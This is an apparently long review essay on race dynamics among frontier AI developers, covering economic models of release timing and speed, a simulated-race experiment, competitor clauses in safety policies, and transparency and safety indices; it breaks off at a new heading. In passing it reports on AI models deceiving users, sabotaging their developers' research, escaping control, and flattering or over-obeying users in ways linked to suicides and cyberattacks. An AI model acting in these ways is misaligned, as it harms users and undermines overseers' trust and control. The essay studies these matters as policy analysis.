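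- The developers trust each other to cooperate.
- They all gain a lot if everyone does.
- A developer that cooperates loses little if a rival doesn't.
- A developer gains little by cheating on a rival that cooperates.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two firms compete year after year. Each earns $10 million a year if both are careful about safety and $6 million if neither is, while a firm that cuts corners alone earns $14 million that year. If neither firm is careful again after one cuts corners, each will stay careful as long as it values next year's money at least half as much as this year's. If cutting corners alone would earn $22 million instead, it has to value next year's money at least three quarters as much. Cooperation is therefore hardest when a single year's lead is very valuable, as many people say it is in AI.

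### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms have already built AI systems and are deciding when to release them. Each system may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, a firm can release its system or test it privately. Release reveals for certain whether a system is safe, but an unsafe system does harm before the firm withdraws it. A private test catches only some unsafe systems. If a firm releases a safe system first and its rival follows, the first firm keeps more than half the market.

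An invented example shows how this can start a race. The whole market is worth $1 billion in profit per period, and each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm serving the whole market would be liable for $4.35 billion if it released an unsafe system. A firm that releases alone without testing therefore loses $70 million on average (80% of $1 billion minus 20% of $4.35 billion). If private tests are perfect, the firms together do best by testing before release. But a firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market instead of 50%, which is worth an extra $100 million if both systems are safe.

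If the two risks are independent, both systems are safe 64% of the time, so the head start is worth $64 million on average, which is too little to justify releasing early alone. But if the rival releases early, joining it costs a firm only $35 million, with the two splitting the market and the expected loss. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if they both waited, and Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release early a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

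Now suppose the systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Both are safe 80% of the time and the head start is worth $80 million, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. A head start is valuable only when the rival's system is also safe, because an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway. Choi and colleagues think such similarity is realistic for AI, because developers use similar methods and many products are built on the same few models.

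When private tests are poor, similarity between the firms' systems can instead delay release. A rival's release is then the best available test of a firm's own system, and the firm gives up nothing to get it. Each firm may wait for the other, so that neither releases even though they would earn more in total if one did. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from racing to waiting. When the chance is very high, neither firm would release early even without competition.

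Choi and colleagues measure this second failure against the firms' joint profits. They find that when the possible harm is very large and the two periods matter equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. Firms that wait would then be acting in society's interest, even if they wait only so that a rival takes the risk.

They also work out how much liability would give a single firm the same reasons to release or wait as society has. Let *D* be the harm from an unsafe system and *C* the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the firm's profit. The right liability is

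L = D / (1 + C)

If consumers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a fifth of the total benefit, so it should pay for a fifth of the harm. Making it pay for all of the harm would lead it to hold back systems that are worth releasing.

With two firms, this rule aligns only their joint interest with society's. Each still gains by getting ahead of the other, so the race can continue. More liability could stop it. In the example with identical risks, neither firm would release early if liability exceeded $4.8 billion, about 10% more than at the start. But when tests are imperfect, the extra liability could keep good systems off the market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that well-designed liability deters unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential. That seems optimistic for the worst cases, because a firm can't pay out more than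 it is worth and might not expect courts to still be operating after a catastrophe.

### What happens when more firms join

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

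The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, yet the firms race anyway. Suppose the winner gains $60 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whoever causes it. With a few firms and a 30% chance of catastrophe, the winner expects to gain $12 billion. With many firms and a 50% chance, it expects to lose $20 billion, but winning is still the better option because a firm that lets a rival win expects to lose $50 billion. In this example, the market reaches its critical size when the chance of catastrophe is 37.5%.

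Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend more on both safety and speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that the researchers see merit in having fewer competitors with more support for each, and in a cautious public project that would encourage private developers to be careful too.

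The model offers one explanation for why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions to develop AI faster. A limit that applied to every firm would let each one slow down without falling behind. The model doesn't rule out a less flattering motive, the wish to burden smaller rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also describes firms racing at an expected loss. In that model, firms do so under a wider range of conditions when the potential catastrophe is greater, because being second looks even worse. If this is correct, warnings about AI risk could make the race harder to stop.

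### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each can see and respond to what the other does. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1 and outside the firms' control. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety has reached. If that firm goes further, a disaster could strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

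A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. When both firms advance together, their profits therefore grow at α − β for each unit of speed. Pacing means that both move at speed *g*. Let *h* be the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, there are three possibilities:

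- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting joint pacing is impossible. The danger is worth less to the firms than the growth they would give up, so they would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

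In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. If the firms start level, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 times its initial rate of profit if both pace and about 0.345 times if both race, so each would be 16% better off under pacing. But a firm that starts slightly ahead and slows down alone gets only about 0.340 times, because its rival catches up and the danger returns. Whether both pace or both race could depend solely on what each firm expects the other to do.

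Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because it lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a fairly small hazard would be enough for pacing. Firms that care more about future profits are also more likely to pace.

Greater danger favours restraint in this model because slowing down reduces the danger. A leader that pauses lets safety catch up, and its rival also wants to survive. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, a firm that holds back mostly gives up its chance to win. Which model fits AI better depends on facts that neither supplies, such as how quickly safety research makes a system safer and how many rivals could carry on alone.

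Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop systems internally before anyone outside can see them. In the middle range of hazard, each firm paces because it expects the other to start racing if it cheats. A long delay before outsiders can see the work weakens that threat. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When no possible hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit. Pacing fails whatever the delay when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any delay when the effective hazard is above the upper one.

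This gives developers a reason to let outsiders track their unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, as one that could do this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing more about rivals raises the risk, because teams choose once and can use the knowledge only to work out how much safety to cut. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Disclosure seems more likely to help if it is continuous and comes with an agreed response to cheating. A single disclosure that two firms are nearly level might make both less careful.

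### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any firm destroys what every firm has at stake, and arriving earlier improves a firm's chance of winning a large commercial prize.

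Gan assumes 18 months of racing, three competing firms and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, all taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research, and that the prize makes up half of the total value at stake. He then sets the importance of a head start at the level that would make firms choose the 18-month pace. With these inputs, a common rule that maximised the firms' joint payoff would stretch the takeoff period to 69 months.

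The reason lies in how much safety a firm demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this as the reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over the whole period. A firm accepts another month only if the reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of firms, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the value at stake. The first term is *N* times the discount rate because each firm counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three firms, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. Under a common rule, no firm gains a lead by hurrying and the firms count all of the danger, so they would accept a month's delay to reduce the danger by 0.25%.

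| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two firms racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three firms, no reward for a head start | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

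Removing the contest alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. That share depends on the order of the calculation. If each firm first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest is therefore a large part of the problem in this model, but the 91% figure is misleading on its own.

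In Gan's model, one firm's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three firms cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would follow a firm that commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they might even speed up after one firm makes a small cut.

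More safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed either. If every firm spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing firms would raise their capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%, but a common rule on speed with the same safety spending would reduce it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

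### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, the race also ends if every firm publishes its capability findings immediately, even with no limit on speed. No firm can then get ahead, and because each firm's research advances all the others, each takes account of all the danger its work adds. The firms slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule.

This result holds only if firms publish all their research immediately. A firm that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who would see the published findings. Because he models only a loss of control over AI, he doesn't count the harm people could do by misusing what the firms publish.

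Partial openness could reduce safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety is lowest when teams are evenly matched, because any of them can still pull ahead by taking less care. Choi and colleagues find that firms with more similar systems are more likely to race. Gan's ideal form of publication avoids this only because nobody can pull ahead. If publication let rivals catch up but each could still move ahead in secret, the race would become closer without ending. Open-weight releases fall well short of Gan's ideal because they share a finished model but not necessarily the research behind it.

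### Where Gan's calibration breaks down

Delay helps only if safety research makes later systems less dangerous. Gan sets the strength of this effect so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, an estimate that also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment. If nobody learned anything during the delay, it would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, and neither racing firms nor a common rule would slow development.

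The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then leads firms to choose the assumed 50%. If κ keeps its original value, firms race harder and choose 95%.

Gan's account of why firms race also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Firms would then race past the assumed speed even without a prize, because they prefer profits sooner and ignore most of the danger they create for others. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of catastrophe below this limit, at 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably replies that these estimates also cover futures in which nobody races at full speed, so the figure for a full-speed race should be higher. Still, people who think the danger is small have little reason to accept his account.

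A common rule with a 69-month takeoff maximises the firms' own payoff. That payoff leaves out both what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from better AI arriving sooner, so the rule is not a recommendation for society. Firms following it would almost stop capability research. The more moderate rule, with at most a year's delay, loses most of the safety benefit and still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

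### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. The table shows what a player earned in each round, in the experiment's currency.

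| Player's choice | Opponent chose safe | Opponent chose unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, and players who tied for first split them. Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

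These rules make a small amount of risk very attractive. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 units. If one of them chose unsafe once, that player would win the prize and could expect about 99 units, even in the group with the highest risk. If both always chose unsafe in that group, each could expect about 7 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They had predicted that players would choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players who were more willing to take risks in a separate test would choose it more often.

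The findings about rivalry come from a later exploratory analysis. The clearest finding is that players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. Falling behind was less consistently linked to unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing unsafe in one version of the analysis. In another version, which did not adjust for the player's first choice, the figure was about 27% and was not statistically significant. When a player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe, each step behind was associated with slightly lower estimated odds of choosing unsafe.

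The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore stronger than the evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis shows associations, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. All the players had a rival, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without one. The players were also members of the public in a short game, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The finding about copying is more useful because it suggests that people may match a rival's carelessness even when they alone bear the risk. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of races that continue because each side expects the other to race.

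### The missing customers

None of these models includes customers who pay more for a more careful developer. This means that *G*, the profit from buyers who can see and value a safeguard in the earlier formula for its private return, is zero in all of them. Gan leaves customers out of the firms' payoffs, and profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend only on capability. Choi and colleagues come closest to including such customers, suggesting that the larger market share of a firm that releases first could partly be a premium for a system that has proved safe in use. But a firm earns that premium by releasing early, so the premium adds to the pressure to hurry.

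The omission may not matter much for speed itself. In Gan's calibration, each month gained in the contest is worth about 2.5% of what a firm has at stake. To cancel that effect for a firm with $1 trillion at stake, customers would have to pay it an extra $25 billion for each month it waited, which is hard to imagine.

The models mostly treat safety as something that slows a firm down or uses up resources it could spend on speed. But buyers who bear the losses from failures, as in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also have reason to pay more for safety. Leaving this out matters more for reliability and for safeguards that buyers can check. Choi and colleagues name a firm's own investment in safety as the obvious next addition to their model.

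*The AI Risk Spectrum* expresses doubt that market pressure will be enough, noting that healthy competition did not stop the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content. Those services are mostly free to users and funded by advertisers, so a dissatisfied user has no payment to withhold. Businesses and governments that buy AI can withhold payment, and they can also write their requirements into a contract.

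## 2023 to 2026: Voluntary safety policies and clauses about competitors

Anthropic's founders hoped that a developer could gain commercially from being careful, and that its rivals would then copy it. They call this a race to the top. The main test of this idea has been the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei (2026) describes the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as proving that a developer can act responsibly and then relying on "market-like forces" to bring its rivals along. A developer adopts a practice and stays commercially successful, so rivals can no longer say they can't afford it. It also publishes its methods, which makes them easy to copy. Job-seeking researchers, and sometimes customers and journalists, favour the company for it, so rivals copy the practice to compete for them.

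Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This adds recruits to the earlier formula for a safeguard's private return, which counted only buyers. Researchers can judge a developer's precautions better than most customers can, and the best researchers are scarce. A safeguard that customers never notice could therefore be worth adopting because it attracts staff. But Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in the theory. The mechanism should also work only when copying the practice costs a rival less than losing the recruits.

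He acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Competition could therefore improve companies' safeguards while making them less cautious about how fast they develop AI.

### What rivals copied

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, three months after Anthropic published its own. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes for its policy, and also points out that some companies have adopted classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with biological weapons.

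Governments probably deserve more credit for the safety policies that followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first policies that February, 17 months after Anthropic's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that 13 organisations had such a policy by October 2025. Laws in several large markets have since begun to require them.

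The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, covers nine developers. Four of them had no safety policy in mid-2026, including Mistral and Z.ai, even though both had publicly promised one by signing the Seoul commitments.

Testing spread less evenly among developers than the policy documents did. The index's reviewers found well-documented testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but "gaping holes" at xAI. None of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials compare people who have the model with people who don't, to measure how much it helps them carry out a dangerous task. Almost none of the developers had arranged a truly independent review of their tests.

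Promises to pause training have lasted the least well of the voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Other developers made similar promises. The Future of Life Institute reported that, by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. This could be because writing a policy takes few resources and running tests takes more, but a developer that pauses could lose its place in the market.

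### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause lets a developer adjust its safeguards based on what rivals have released. Williams and colleagues found such clauses, explicit or implied, in six of the 13 policies. The table shows Anthropic's current version, from July 2026, and the others as of October 2025.

| Developer | First policy | How rivals affect its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
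| OpenAI | December 2023 | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
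| Amazon | February 2025 | Counts only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that lowering OpenAI's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition keeps OpenAI's standard above a careless rival's, but it could still fall almost to the rival's level.

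The clauses of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon work less directly. None of these companies says it will lower a safeguard because a rival has. But if they count rivals' models among the existing tools, each dangerous model a rival releases makes their next model look less dangerous by comparison. A model that would have crossed the threshold in 2025 might not cross it in 2027, even though it could do just as much harm.

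Anthropic broadened its clause about competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. The companies may have been loosening their terms to match one another, or they may have faced the same pressure at the same time. Google DeepMind partly reversed its change in September 2025, when it deleted a line that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept some milder wording.

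### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

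The rewrite of February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
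- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's help with research has doubled the rate of AI progress.

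The second and third commitments write a race to the top into the policy, because a rival can raise Anthropic's standard by raising its own. But no commitment requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation in which *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

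Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. Third, some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

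Competition was therefore one of Anthropic's stated reasons for changing the policy. Anthropic was anticipating a situation that it wrote had not yet occurred, in which a developer pauses while less careful rivals continue. So far, it has given up the standard that might have weakened its competitive position, but has kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025, which it says came at a reasonable cost.

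According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it would have broken under pressure might have misled the public more than an honest statement of its limits. However, the old promise was valuable partly because it was hard to escape, and Anthropic's new published goals are explicitly not binding. The company does seem to take them seriously. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early.

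### Why matching a careless rival can raise the total risk

The case for competitor clauses rests on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a terrorist who knows about that model and can run it gains nothing from a second one. A careful developer that keeps its filters then inconveniences honest customers and prevents little harm.

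The argument for a clause about pausing is even stronger. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a slower pace because each expects the other to race in response to cheating. A promise to be as careful as one's rivals could also help by making that bargain explicit, provided each firm can see what the others are doing.

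Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is often sensible, but doubt that developers can measure it against rivals' models. A developer would have to know how dangerous a rival's model is, which is hard to establish even for its own. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. The developer would also have to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and rivals keep some of them secret. Overestimating a rival's risk could save a developer money by justifying weaker safeguards, so commercial pressure could easily bias the judgment.

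Even a correct judgment about a rival leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three:

- Criminals know that the rival's model will help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using two models together.

They doubt the first two and think the third unlikely. A criminal may use the best-known model, or may lack the computers and skill to run an open-weight one. Different models also have different strengths, so a criminal may do more harm with two together than with either alone.

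The number of accidents depends on how many people use an unsafe model. In a hypothetical example, a careless developer has 20 million users, and its model gives dangerous medical advice to one in 10,000 of them, or 2,000 people. A careful developer has 80 million users and a rate of one in 100,000, or 800 people. If the careful developer drops its safeguards because an equally capable model lacks them, and its rate rises to one in 10,000, then 8,000 of its users get dangerous advice and the total for both developers rises from 2,800 to 10,000. The clause about competitors makes the least sense for accidents, because most of the people at risk never used the rival's model.

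The risk of losing control of at least one model can also rise with the number of models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If six developers each make one change that raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 34%, though each could truthfully call its own contribution small. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe even while rivals keep racing.

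Other industries usually use a stricter comparison. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing technology. A regulator would hardly let an airline cut maintenance because a competitor had more crashes. A competitor clause compares a firm with a less careful rival, so a single firm that lowers its standards could lower them for everyone.

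Courts might make it more expensive to lower safety standards in this way. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer that weakened a safeguard it had introduced would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. In some places, courts can also hold each of several companies liable for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. Their example is a worker who inhaled asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. If courts treat AI the same way, adopting a safeguard would make it more expensive to drop later, which is necessary for standards to ratchet upward.

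### Two measures of practice over time

Two groups have repeatedly scored what developers disclose and do, as distinct from what their policies promise. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives each company one point, up to a total of 100, for each kind of information the company publishes about how it builds, tests and distributes its main model.

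| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same questions, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New and often stricter questions; researchers compiled the information for six companies |

The average transparency scores exaggerate both the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024 companies could add new information, and on average they did so on about 17 of the 100 points. In 2025 the researchers made the criteria stricter and added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score of 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Google's by 6, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

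Some of the decline is unrelated to the new questions. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report. In 2025, only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training.

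Wan and colleagues also note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 and sell mainly to businesses, which may well demand more documentation. But Amazon also aims its models at businesses, and it scored in the middle. The top three are not competing to build the most capable model, so they may have fewer secrets to protect.

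The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring safety itself. Independent experts grade each developer from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, harms already caused and plans for controlling much more capable AI. The table shows the six developers that appear in all four editions.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
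| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for AI companies mostly rose during 2025 and then stalled. Small changes mean little, because reviewers choose their own weights and rely mainly on what companies publish. The institute reports OpenAI's latest score as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, that could lower a company's grade without any change in its conduct. The institute isn't neutral either, since developers can earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised.

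The gap between the best and worst grades is more informative, because it should have narrowed if a careful leader were pulling everyone upwards. xAI has fallen to an F while Anthropic has held a C+. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have improved since 2024, which is consistent with a race to the top among some developers. In July 2026, no developer scored above D+ for its plans to control much more capable AI, the area where customers have the least reason to reward improvement.

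### Shorter tests and late reports

Neither index measures how much time developers spend on testing, which a race to release should affect most directly. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. Automated testing could explain some of the difference, so shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, when people were already using the model.

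In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It then extended the interval between full rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing. The change may have improved each round, but it also gave models more time to improve between tests.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after the company had used the model broadly in-house for a period. This order does not raise the risk of misuse by the public, since the public did not yet have the model. It matters more for the risk that a model sabotages the developer's own work.

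These cases show that a company can cut testing time without breaking any explicit promise in its published policy, but none proves that a rival caused the delay or the haste.

### Whether customers' demands make models safer

Rinehart's optimistic view, that pressure to release new models has driven progress on alignment, has a plausible commercial basis. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them, so a developer that can make its models behave can release them sooner and sell more. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that the automated auditor Petri matters because researchers finally have a score they can work to improve. Rinehart also borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that societies become safer mostly by trying things and correcting mistakes, which would mean that halting development also halts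 the learning.

Customers can punish companies only for the failures they notice. A programmer will complain about a model that deletes files or falsely reports that its code works, but not about a danger that never shows up in ordinary use.

Rinehart partly answers this by pointing out that Petri tests for deception and sabotage that customers might miss, and both of these also fell. Developers also use their own models heavily, so a model that sabotaged research would hurt its developer first. This gives developers a reason to look for hidden failures that no outside customer would pay them to find. But a developer bears only part of the harm if such a failure spreads beyond the company, and it can fix only the failures its tests detect. Rinehart warns that the improvement may not continue as models become more capable.

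Customers may also prefer less safe behavior. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, came from models that agreed with users or obeyed them too readily. A chatbot that agrees with a distressed user may keep that user coming back, and a model that follows every instruction can help a hacker as much as an honest programmer. Competition for customers gives developers a good reason to fix models that disobey instructions, but a much weaker reason to make models refuse requests or disagree with users.

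## 2024 to 2026: AI rules in the EU, California and other large markets

By the end of 2026, the European Union and California had turned several of AI developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. If trading up works for AI as it did for car exhaust standards, developers should apply the strictest large market's rules to customers everywhere, and other governments should copy those rules.

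### A forecast from 2022

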